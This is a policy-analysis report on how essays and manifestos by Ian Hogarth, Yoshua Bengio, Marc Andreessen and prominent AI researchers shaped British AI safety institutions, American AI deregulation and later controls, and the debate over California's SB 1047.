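World leaders and company heads met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Beforehand, the Institute for Government (2023), a British think tank, noted criticism of the narrow guest list and of a "doom-laden focus" on hypothetical risks. But Matt Clifford, who helped organise the summit, told the UK Parliament that its idea of safety also covered bias, misinformation and election interference. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a non-binding declaration that warned of possible catastrophic harm. The Institute for Government judged afterwards, in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*,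 that the event had achieved its aims. The engineering body IET reported that Sunak also used the summit to turn the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, still chaired by Hogarth.

| Hogarth's proposal, April 2023 | What the government did by the end of 2023 |
|---|---|
| Confine work on superintelligence to one secure site and outlaw it elsewhere | No restriction |
| Turn the labs into an international body like Cern | A non-binding declaration and a joint scientific report |
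| Regulate access to the newest AI hardware during 2023 | No British limits, and public money for a supercomputer |
| Question lab heads under oath, with independent experts | Private talks in Downing Street |
| Obtain complete records of security problems found in testing | Its own tests, with the labs' consent |
| Urge the labs to cooperate closely or merge | Separate voluntary agreements with each lab |

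The government adopted none of the essay's unusual proposals. It did pay public researchers to study the risks, which follows from the essay's diagnosis, but many people were recommending that in 2023. The essay therefore does badly on the test of shared content. Its strictest idea came up again in September 2026, when more than 70 MPs and peers asked the government to support a bill to ban superintelligence. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, as Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

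### Why Hogarth, and what else moved Sunak

The government had promised the taskforce a month before the essay appeared, so the essay cannot have been the reason for it. The essay could still have influenced who led the taskforce and how its purpose changed.

The notice of Hogarth's appointment as chair cited his annual report, his companies, his commercial experience and his connections across the AI sector, but did not mention the essay. This is weak evidence that the essay played no part, because a press office had good reason not to advertise an article that proposed outlawing what the government's new partners were doing. The timing means the essay could have influenced the choice. On 11 June, in *Sunak eyes Songkick founder to chair government's AI taskforce* (2023), Sky News quoted a Whitehall source who said Hogarth had become the frontrunner in recent days. The essay had been public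 for two months by then, and someone involved had very likely read it.

The essay probably helped by showing that a well-connected investor took the danger seriously and would accept a cost for it. He later sold his Anthropic stake to avoid a conflict of interest, a choice he called "expensive" in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026). But his record would have made him a plausible candidate even without the essay, and an unknown writer with the same arguments probably would not have got the job. No official is on record as saying that the essay did more than help.

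The evidence about the change of purpose is better, and most of it points to the companies. On 24 May Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind met Sunak at 10 Downing Street. Two people with knowledge of the meeting told TIME that Sunak surprised the visitors by raising the risks and asked why they had signed a statement ranking AI with pandemics and nuclear war. This account cannot be quite right, because the Center for AI Safety published the statement six days later. Sunak may have seen the text early, or the sources may have merged two conversations. Either way, the government's own account of the meeting lists "existential threats" among the subjects discussed.

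Sunak later told The New York Times that the three had said AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace "surprising even to them". The taskforce already existed, so the newspaper oversimplifies when it traces the institute to that meeting. But the meeting did produce the promise of access, without which the taskforce could have tested very little. In a speech on 12 June, Sunak said that "the very pioneers of AI are warning us", crediting the people who build AI rather than an investor writing in a newspaper. He also said that "leading on AI also means leading on AI safety", which suggests a political motive, since AI safety was a field in which a medium-sized country outside the European Union could lead.

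Others could also claim some credit for the taskforce and the institute. Clifford, an entrepreneur who knew the lab heads personally, helped to design the taskforce in spring 2023, according to TIME. UKTN (2024) describes Nitarshan Rajkumar, a policy adviser who had joined the civil service in 2022, as a founding member of the institute and a leading figure behind the summit. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank run by the former prime minister, recommended that the taskforce report directly to the prime minister, and according to the appointment notice, Hogarth would do so. However, the government was copying its Covid vaccine taskforce, which had worked in much the same way, so the match is weak evidence of the think tank's influence.

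Critics viewed the same connections less favourably. Byline Times (2023) pointed out that Paul Christiano, a member of the taskforce, had worked at OpenAI until 2021, and that the government had chosen his research centre as a partner for the summit. The essay itself opens with a dinner party of AI experts in London. If a small network of people who already agreed with one another designed the policy, the essay may have been as much a product of that network as a cause of the policy.

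### The institute's budget, name and present role

The institute now has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and over £15 million to give in grants. In May 2026, the New York Times put its total government backing at £360 million, while its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million for the year. It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, according to Longterm Wiki. Ministers said at the time that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which narrowed the definition of safety that Clifford had given MPs. In July 2026, under *AI to power change at the heart of government*, responsibility for the institute moved from the technology department to the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet.

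The institute's testers have found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model they have examined. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had held back because of its hacking ability. The institute published findings on the model six days after Anthropic announced it. It also works on how the state should respond to incidents involving AI agents, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

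The institute still cannot make a company hand over a model. In September 2026 the White House asked the labs to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, report that access returned after 17 days and conclude that the institute can no longer take it for granted. Hogarth had called for compulsion in his essay. The government instead chose a voluntary arrangement, which was quick to set up but which another government could interrupt with a request.

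The institute now issues warnings itself. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, quoted to MPs a letter from its leaders warning that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Self (2026), in *Burnham*, reports that the prime minister announced a cabinet committee on AI and called for international agreement on human control, transparency, independent checks and misuse. Burnham wants a G20 compact on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

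An official letter from the government's own testers has advantages over a magazine essay, including that its recipient is obliged to take it seriously. But the letter was not the only influence. Burnham had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days earlier, and a cyberattack that he blamed on AI tools had just disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions.

### Yoshua Bengio and the International AI Safety Report

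Yoshua Bengio took a similar route to a government role but, as a Turing Award winner, started from a much stronger position. In April 2023, Bengio (2023) published a blog post about his decision to sign the pause letter, and he later wrote longer posts on how dangerous AI might arise. He testified to the US Senate in July and was on the advisory board of Hogarth's taskforce by September.

On 24 October, a week before Bletchley, Bengio and more than 20 co-authors released a paper, which *Science* published in revised form in May 2024 as "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress". They argued that companies were racing to build systems that act on their own, while safety research and government oversight lagged far behind. They wanted large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They also said governments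 should require developers to report incidents, protect whistleblowers and let outside auditors examine models. They proposed rules that would tighten automatically when AI reached certain capabilities, up to a halt in development.

At Bletchley the British government announced that Bengio would lead an international report on the science of AI safety. The joint paper is unlikely to have earned him the role, because it had been public for only nine days and officials do not usually choose the leader of such a project that fast. His earlier essays had been out long enough that they could have influenced the choice. The announcement mentioned his Turing Award and his seat on a UN scientific advisory board, but not his essays. He had also built up a large AI research institute in Montreal, which was useful experience for coordinating the many scientists involved in the report.

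Bengio got the post more for his standing than for his writing, judging by a rough comparison with the other two winners of the 2018 award. Yann LeCun mocked the pause letter and called people with such fears "doomers", so he would have been a strange choice. Geoffrey Hinton shared Bengio's concern and co-wrote the October paper, but he had just retired from Google. The prize probably made a few people plausible candidates for the post, and their public positions narrowed the choice. Bengio's essays set out his position, but it was already mostly clear from his signature on the pause letter.

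Bengio's panel published an interim report in May 2024, the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. About 100 experts contribute, and around 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD nominate advisers. The report summarises evidence and, by design, recommends no policies. Chairing the panel therefore gave Bengio a large say in what governments accept as fact about AI risk, but he could not use the position to press for the measures in his own paper. No government has adopted the paper's most distinctive demand, the one-third share for safety research. He has continued to argue for legislation under his own name, including in California.

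## Marc Andreessen's manifestos and the American turn away from AI regulation

While Ian Hogarth and Yoshua Bengio were taking up posts with the British government, the American investor Marc Andreessen was arguing that governments should let companies build AI as fast as they can. Andreessen co-founded the browser company Netscape and later, with Ben Horowitz, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI and many smaller AI companies. He published three texts on the subject between June 2023 and July 2024, the last with Horowitz. In 2025 President Donald Trump repealed his predecessor's main AI order, adopted a plan to speed up AI development and set out to overturn state AI laws. Much of this resembles what Andreessen had asked for, but officials in Trump's first term had already taken similar positions, and policy went against Andreessen on skilled immigration,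 the clearest point of disagreement.

### "Why AI Will Save the World"

Andreessen published "Why AI will save the world" on the website of his firm, a16z, a week after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. He told the technology writer Ben Thompson that he wrote the 7,000-word essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*).

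Andreessen argued that developing AI is a moral obligation because intelligence improves almost everything people care about, from health to income, and AI can add to it. To explain why anyone would want to restrict AI, he borrowed a distinction from economists. During Prohibition, Baptists supported the ban on alcohol out of conviction, while bootleggers profited because the ban removed their legal competitors. Similarly, he argued, people who sincerely fear AI give cover to companies that want regulation to keep out rivals. The bootlegger label could also fit investors, such as Andreessen, who profit when governments leave AI companies alone. He accepted that critics' motives do not determine whether their concerns are valid, and went on to discuss five risks.

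Andreessen called the fear of extinction a "category error". He argued that AI is code that people own and control, that it has no goals, and that nobody who warns of disaster offers a testable hypothesis. The humanities scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, complained that Andreessen called his opponents a cult instead of answering them, although Jacobs also doubts that AI will kill everyone. The complaint is a little unfair, because the essay does answer them, but the answer is weak. Norbert Wiener's worry in 1960 was about a fast machine with the wrong purpose, which need not be alive. The demand for a test is a better point, since few people who warned of extinction in 2023 could say what evidence would reassure them, though Andreessen proposed no test of his own confidence either.

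Andreessen also predicted that any rule against harmful AI output would grow into censorship, as he believed had happened on social media. Jacobs replied that there could be no laws at all if the possibility of abuse were reason enough to reject a rule. Andreessen himself accepted bans on child sexual abuse images and incitement to violence. If those limits can hold without expanding, he was wrong to claim that any limit inevitably leads to censorship.

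On jobs, Andreessen relied on the standard economic argument that machines make goods cheaper, people spend the savings on other things, and the new demand creates new work. Jacobs granted part of this but pointed out that the new jobs may be less satisfying than the old ones. A more serious problem is that the argument assumes people will stay good enough at something to earn a living from it. Andreessen answered that if AI did all existing work, prices would fall almost to zero and new industries would appear. But people without savings or wages would still depend on someone else's help.

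Andreessen also argues that AI would not increase inequality, because the owners of a technology make the most money by selling it to everyone. Nonzero's *Is Marc Andreessen just flat-out dumb?* answers that cheap access to AI does not spread control over it. If millions of people consult the same AI system every day, its owners can influence those people's politics and purchases. Andreessen's argument is about who can use AI and does not address this influence.

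Andreessen accepted only the fifth risk, that criminals and hostile states would use AI. He thought existing laws and defensive uses of AI could deal with it. He said the greatest danger was China winning "global AI dominance". His plan had five points: let large companies build AI quickly but deny them protection from competition, let start-ups build it quickly too, let open-source AI spread freely, have government and business use AI for defence, and mobilise government and business to beat China.

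### The manifesto and "Little Tech"

Four months later, Andreessen turned these views into a creed in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He argued that only technology can sustain growth, because populations are falling and natural resources are limited. He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called the resulting deaths a form of murder. He also described "existential risk", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management" as slogans of a campaign against technology.

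In his murder argument, Andreessen counts only the lives that AI might save. By the same reasoning, releasing a system too early would be murder if it killed people, so the real dispute is about how likely each outcome is. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) objected that he ignored or belittled evidence of the harm technologies have done. *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (Meyer, 2023) disputed his claims that techno-optimism was not a political philosophy and that its followers were not utopians.

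Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) noted that Andreessen's own firm has a code of ethics and that Meta, on whose board he sits, employs many people in trust and safety. The article also suggested the best defence of him, which is that he put his enemies' names in quotation marks and so may have objected only to reasonable practices that people had taken too far. But he gave readers no way to tell when that had happened. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, agreed with much of the manifesto but thought AI was unlike earlier inventions, and wanted society to speed up defensive technologies in particular. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also published counterarguments, after which Andreessen blocked him on Twitter, according to the Wikipedia article *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*.

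The third text was closer to a political programme. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) argued that bad government policy had become the greatest threat to start-ups, partly because large companies use regulation to shut them out. They complained of aggressive investigations into cryptocurrency, blocked takeovers and a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains (the rise in value of assets the owner has not sold). They promised to support politicians who backed start-ups and oppose those who were hostile to start-ups, whatever their other views, and to work with sympathetic politicians who had concerns.

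Karpf (2024), in *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, pointed out that the firm had already put nearly $50 million into political committees, most of it into Fairshake, which campaigns for the cryptocurrency industry. The charge of self-interest is partly fair, since venture investors often make their money by selling start-ups to large companies and would themselves pay the tax. But Andreessen and Horowitz were open about defending their own business, and their point about cost is valid whatever their motives, because a rule that requires a team of lawyers hurts a company of ten people more than it hurts Google. Lawmakers can meet that concern by exempting small companies, a much more modest step than leaving AI unregulated.

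### The proposals and the policies of 2025

On his first day in office, 20 January 2025, Trump revoked President Joe Biden's October 2023 order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to report safety tests to the government. Three days later, the Trump administration's order *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called for an action plan within 180 days. The resulting plan, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), covers innovation, infrastructure and diplomacy. In December, five months after the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, Trump issued another order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones.

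| Proposal in the three texts | American policy in 2025 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Let companies build AI as fast as they can | Repeal of Biden's order; January order; reviews of federal rules in the Action Plan | Substance |
| Stop large companies using regulation against start-ups | Action Plan quotes Vice President J. D. Vance on "incumbents"; December order mentions costs to start-ups | Substance, some wording |
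| Let open-source AI spread freely | Action Plan supports open models and leaves release decisions to developers | Substance |
| Beat China to "global AI dominance" | January and December orders use the same phrase for the American goal | Substance and wording |
| Keep "social engineers" from controlling AI output | Action Plan opposes "social engineering agendas", but makes officials judge whether models they buy are biased | Wording more than substance |
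| Use AI for cyber and biological defence | Action Plan has sections on both subjects | Substance |
| Expand nuclear power | Action Plan favours new nuclear generation | Substance |
| Admit more skilled immigrants | Nothing in the Action Plan; a $100,000 fee on new H-1B skilled-worker visas from September | None |
| Treat warnings about AI risk as a moral panic | Action Plan funds research on understanding and controlling AI, and tests for security risks | None |
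| No proposal on state AI laws | December order against them | None |
| No proposal on chip exports | Action Plan calls for stricter enforcement of export controls | None |

The policies match Andreessen's general direction more closely than his specific proposals. None of the three texts calls for repealing Biden's order, and the first two appeared before Biden signed it. None of the three mentions state AI laws, though the firm later lobbied against such laws. In July 2025 the White House was still fairly cautious about state laws. It wanted to steer federal money away from states with burdensome rules but not to interfere with "prudent" laws.

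The shared phrases are weak evidence of influence, because many American politicians and officials who worried about China spoke of dominance and a race, and conservatives had complained about social engineering for decades. The White House (2025) also quoted Trump's AI adviser David Sacks on the need to "avoid Orwellian uses of AI". Andreessen had referred to George Orwell's *1984* in both of his 2023 texts, but this is weak evidence too, because many people who write about censorship refer to the book.

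### What Trump's officials already thought

The best rival explanation is that the administration would have done much the same if Andreessen had written nothing. In February 2019 Trump signed an order on "American leadership" in AI that told agencies to reduce barriers to its use. Michael Kratsios, who was then in charge of technology policy, became one of the three signatories of the Action Plan in 2025. In a November 2020 memorandum, the White House budget office told agencies to avoid rules that needlessly hampered AI. It also raised the possibility of acting against burdensome and inconsistent state laws, five years before the December order.

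The timing also favours this explanation. Trump promised at a rally in Iowa on 2 December 2023 to cancel Biden's order on his first day back in office, after Andreessen's first two texts but seven months before Andreessen endorsed him. The Republican platform repeated the promise on 8 July 2024, three days after "The Little Tech Agenda" appeared, too soon for that text to have had much effect on the platform. The platform called for AI development rooted in "Free Speech and Human Flourishing", and the January order gives promoting "human flourishing" as a reason for its policy. The platform is therefore a more likely source for the order's language than anything Andreessen wrote.

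Skilled immigration is the most useful item in the table for judging Andreessen's influence, because he and much of Trump's party disagreed about it. Where they agreed, policy followed both of them, so those cases cannot show which of them mattered. Sriram Krishnan, a partner at Andreessen's firm, had supported lifting the country limits on green cards. When Trump named him as a White House adviser in December 2024, some Trump supporters attacked the appointment over this. Trump defended skilled visas at the time, but he imposed the fee nine months later.

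Andreessen's essay is more likely to have influenced policy on open-source AI, because Republicans had no settled position on it in 2023. Some senators had criticised Meta for releasing its models. By July 2025 the White House was saying that open models had "geostrategic value", which FedScoop (2025) called a strong endorsement. But Meta had also lobbied for open models, and Biden's own Commerce Department had advised against restricting them in July 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful open model, which gave officials a new reason to want American ones. The essay may have helped bring about the White House's endorsement, but it was not necessary.

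The argument about large companies and regulation has a clearer connection to Andreessen. Vance had been a venture capitalist, and Andreessen was one of his fund's backers. In a Senate hearing in July 2024, Vance worried that the leading AI companies were asking for safety rules that would protect them from competitors. In Paris the following February, he warned again that heavy regulation would benefit incumbents. A month later, he said he belonged to both the "techno-optimists" and the populist right. This comes close to a senior official adopting Andreessen's terms, but Vance was speaking at a conference run by Andreessen's firm, where a guest would naturally be polite.

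### Appointments and access

Sacks and Krishnan gave the venture capital industry more direct influence on policy than any essay could. Sacks, an investor who co-hosts the *All-In* podcast, held a fundraiser for Trump in June 2024 and became the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Krishnan worked with him as senior policy adviser on AI. CSET's *Trump’s Plan for AI* lists Sacks as an author of the Action Plan, alongside Kratsios and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, and Nextgov's *White House unveils AI action plan targeting regulation and ‘ideological bias’* (2025) describes him presenting it to reporters. Trump then signed related orders at a summit that Sacks's podcast had helped organise. The December order gave the holder of Sacks's post a role in six of its nine sections, including helping to draft a law to override state rules.

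These appointments are good evidence that investors influenced policy, but not that Andreessen's writing did. Sacks had his own audience and had raised money for the president. Krishnan was working for Andreessen when the essays appeared, so he did not need them to learn the firm's views. The investors also did not have sole control of the plan. The Wikipedia article *AI Action Plan* names Dean Ball as its main drafter on the White House staff. Ball was a policy researcher who had written a regular newsletter on AI before joining the government. R Street's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* reports that the White House had also received more than 10,000 public comments.

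Andreessen said in December 2024 that he had spent about half his time since the election at Trump's Florida residence, helping with the transition. In March 2026, Sacks left the adviser's post to co-chair the president's council of science and technology advisers, and Andreessen became a member of the council. The manifestos had made Andreessen's opinions well known, but the endorsement he and Horowitz gave Trump in July 2024 probably did more to gain him this access. They announced it in an episode of their podcast, *Trump Vs. Biden* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024), which they presented as a discussion of "The Little Tech Agenda", so the agenda served partly as a public justification for their choice. The New York Times, as cited in the Wikipedia article on the manifesto, attributed Andreessen's change of allegiance to Biden's proposed minimum tax on billionaires.

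### Leading the Future

In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other donors launched a super PAC called Leading the Future, with pledges of more than $100 million. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), the super PACs backed by OpenAI and Andreessen's firm wanted to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who proposed them.

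This money cannot explain the repeal of Biden's order, the January order or the Action Plan, because all three came before the launch. The December order came after the launch but before nearly all the spending. Officials may have had future donations in mind, but nobody has shown that the prospect of them affected the order.

The 2026 figures come from *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of official records that Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises. Leading the Future and Public First, a rival network that favours regulation, spent a combined $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing one congressional candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI bill in the New York legislature. Bores lost in June, but thought the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". By 26 October Leading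 the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and still held $34 million. It had also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog group says this broke disclosure rules.

The industry did poorly in November. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted the AI and cryptocurrency committees together and found that their side had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. The committees had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. In a later analysis, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) observed that the committees were undefeated only in races their candidates were always going to win. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super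 PACs supported lost. Both the money and the essays seem to have worked best on politicians who already agreed with the industry.

### The controls of 2026

By then the administration itself had begun to restrict AI models. Trump's June 2026 order set up a voluntary framework that lets the government examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Trump's order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) judges that the arrangement amounts to licensing in practice.

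Andreessen had argued in 2023 that existing criminal law and defensive uses of AI were enough to deal with dangerous uses, but the administration evidently no longer agreed. The Action Plan already included a section on testing frontier models for national security risks, written while Sacks was in office, so the change was less sudden than it looks. By the spring of 2026, the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model had also given officials a concrete reason to act. The new controls apply only to the most capable models, so they spare most of the start-ups that Andreessen and Horowitz had set out to defend.

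## Researchers on both sides of California's AI safety bills

In the summer of 2024 Andreessen Horowitz was also fighting a bill in California. SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest AI models guard against catastrophic misuse, and it divided the field's most prominent researchers. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton publicly supported it, as did Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor whose image collection ImageNet helped start the current AI boom, opposed it. So did Andrew Ng, an AI entrepreneur and investor, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, chose Li to help lead a group of experts, and signed a narrower law, SB 53, a year later.

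Bengio, Li and Ng each wrote fewer than 1,000 words, too few for their articles to count as substantive essays, and LeCun only posted on social media. But famous researchers argued on both sides, so fame alone cannot explain why one side won.

### What SB 1047 required

The bill's author was Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. The blog Astral Codex Ten traces the bill partly to a conversation in which a woman the blogger knows explained AI risk to a state senator.

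The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for computing. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further), if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, told TIME in June 2024 that no existing system would qualify.

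Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm" and take reasonable care to prevent such harm. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. Critical harm included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from crimes a model committed with little human oversight. The bill also covered other harms of similar gravity, but excluded those caused by information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

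The bill also required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. They had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and could not punish employees or contractors who reported dangers to the state. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek up to 10% of the model's computing cost for a first offence and 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the maximum penalties would be $20 million and $60 million.

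### The arguments in print

On 7 August Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. They stressed how much it left to the companies, which would need no licence, would assess their own risks and would not be strictly liable for a catastrophe. A company could not avoid the rules by leaving California, because the bill applied to anyone doing business there. They also argued that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. This does not follow, because audits and paperwork cost money whether or not the danger is real.

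A day earlier, Li (2024) had predicted in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* that the bill would damage open-source AI, university research and small companies. She objected mainly to the "kill switch", writing that programmers would hesitate to build on a model if its original developer might have to delete it. She also thought it unfair to hold developers liable for misuse they could not foresee, and complained that the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes.

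Li was wrong about the kill switch, because the shutdown duty applied only to models the developer still controlled, as Wiener had pointed out in July. Bengio (2024) made the same reply to her on 15 August in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered her point about liability by observing that the bill required developers to take reasonable safeguards against a few severe harms, not to foresee every use. Li conceded that university models fell below the thresholds, but thought more public investment could bring them under the bill. A university would have had to spend over $100 million training one model for that to happen.

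Li's broader worry about open models was better founded. The bill's duty of reasonable care extended to copies that other people had modified. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot control those copies or take them back, so it would have had to judge the danger beforehand, and some companies might have decided not to publish. Bengio thought companies should have to make that judgement. He cited an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child sexual abuse images and that nobody could withdraw. Li and Bengio therefore disagreed more about whether an irreversible release should need justification than about what the bill would do.

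In TIME's *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024), Andrew Ng objected to the bill's basic design, arguing that legislators should regulate harmful uses of AI, such as fake product reviews, and leave the underlying technology alone. He compared the technology to a motor, which can power a blender or a guided bomb, and wrote that it makes more sense to regulate the blender than the motor. Anthropic (2024) had answered a similar argument a month earlier in a letter to the legislature. It agreed that courts should not blame a laptop's manufacturer if a terrorist uses the laptop to plan an attack. But developers can train an AI system to refuse destructive requests, which gives them a control over misuse that the makers of laptops and motors lack. Ng's analogy fits open models better, because users can remove such training from them.

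LeCun predicted that without open-source AI, "AI start-ups will just die" (quoted in The Nation, 2024). In September, more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies urged Newsom to sign the bill, in a letter that Hinton endorsed. They warned that the most powerful models might soon help people obtain biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure (Axios, *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*, 2024). LeCun attributed such views to inexperience and "wild overestimates of their employer's lead", according to VentureBeat. The hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model has since supported the employees' view.

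### Who stood to gain

Li had founded World Labs, an AI company worth about $1 billion, with money from Andreessen Horowitz. Lovely writes in *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* that neither Li's Fortune article nor the members of Congress who cited it mentioned this. Readers should have known about it, but the bill would probably not have applied to World Labs, which had raised only $230 million in all and was unlikely to spend $100 million on training one model soon. Andreessen Horowitz's interest was clearer, since it had set up a website urging Californians to write to the legislature against the bill.

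The note under Ng's article listed his investment fund and companies. LeCun's employer, Meta, was the best-known American publisher of open models.

Supporters had interests too. A note under Bengio's article disclosed that Wiener's office had "facilitated" it, so the article was partly a product of the campaign for the bill. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety had co-sponsored SB 1047, had co-founded a company that tests AI models and might have gained customers from the law. He gave up his stake after critics complained. These interests make the sides people took less surprising, but they don't show whose arguments were right.

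### What Anthropic's letters changed

Anthropic addressed its letter of 23 July to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly's appropriations committee. It promised to support the bill if the legislature made all the changes the company requested, but said it might not otherwise. The committee approved an amended version on 15 August. The table compares some of the requests with the bill the legislature passed two weeks later.

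| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 as passed |
|---|---|
| Abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division, a new regulator | Yes, but another agency received some of its powers |
| Consider the quality of a company's safety protocol when judging whether it took reasonable care | Yes |
| Drop a section on uniform pricing of computing and AI models | Yes |
| Remove criminal penalties and references to perjury | Yes |
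| Limit enforcement before any harm has occurred | Partly; the Attorney General could still seek court orders |
| Count fine-tuning as creating a new model only above $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is higher | Partly; $10 million and a computing threshold |
| Allow 15 days for incident reports instead of 72 hours | No |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud-computing customers | No |
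| Exclude contractors from the whistleblower rules | No |

On 21 August Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom that the amended bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" (Anthropic, 2024). He said Anthropic thought the bill's benefits now "likely" outweighed its drawbacks, but was not certain. Wiener said the amendments had addressed "core concerns from industry leaders", according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024).

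Anthropic's letter had the best-documented effect of any text in this case. The company asked for unusually specific changes three weeks before the amendments, which both sides described as a response to industry's concerns. Other critics had also attacked the perjury clause, so Anthropic does not deserve all the credit for that change. Anthropic also had leverage because Wiener needed the support of at least one leading lab, whereas Li had only offered to collaborate with him.

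### How politicians used the researchers' writing

Supporters' writing reached officials first. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a June analysis by legislative staff for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, begins by quoting an open letter from current and former employees of frontier AI companies about the technology's dangers.

Opponents made more use of Li. California's main business lobby, CalChamber (2024), quoted her article against the bill within three days. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California cited it when they asked Newsom to veto the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also cited it in a statement on 16 August, calling Li "one of the top AI thinkers globally". Pelosi may also have had a personal motive, because Wiener was interested in her seat in Congress, as Fortune (2024) reported.

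Pelosi seems to have adopted Li's framing as well as relied on her authority. Li wrote that the bill would hurt "the public sector, academia, and 'little tech'". After the veto, Pelosi thanked Newsom for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia — not big tech", in a post quoted in Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Andreessen and Horowitz had published "The Little Tech Agenda" a month before Li's article, so her article may have spread their framing to Democrats who would not have cited the two investors.

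But Li's article did not start the Democratic opposition in Congress. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August, one day after the article appeared. She cited an academic paper and a federal report on open models, and warned that companies might leave California. House Science Committee Democrats later wrote to the Assembly's speaker, citing a technical research paper which argued that apparent sudden leaps in language models' abilities can result from how researchers measure them.

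The opposition changed votes. The state Senate passed the original bill 32 to 1 in May but approved the final version only 29 to 9 in August, even though amendments had made it milder.

### Newsom's veto message

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) named no researcher or article. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing. But he accepted that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and rejected the view that the state had no role.

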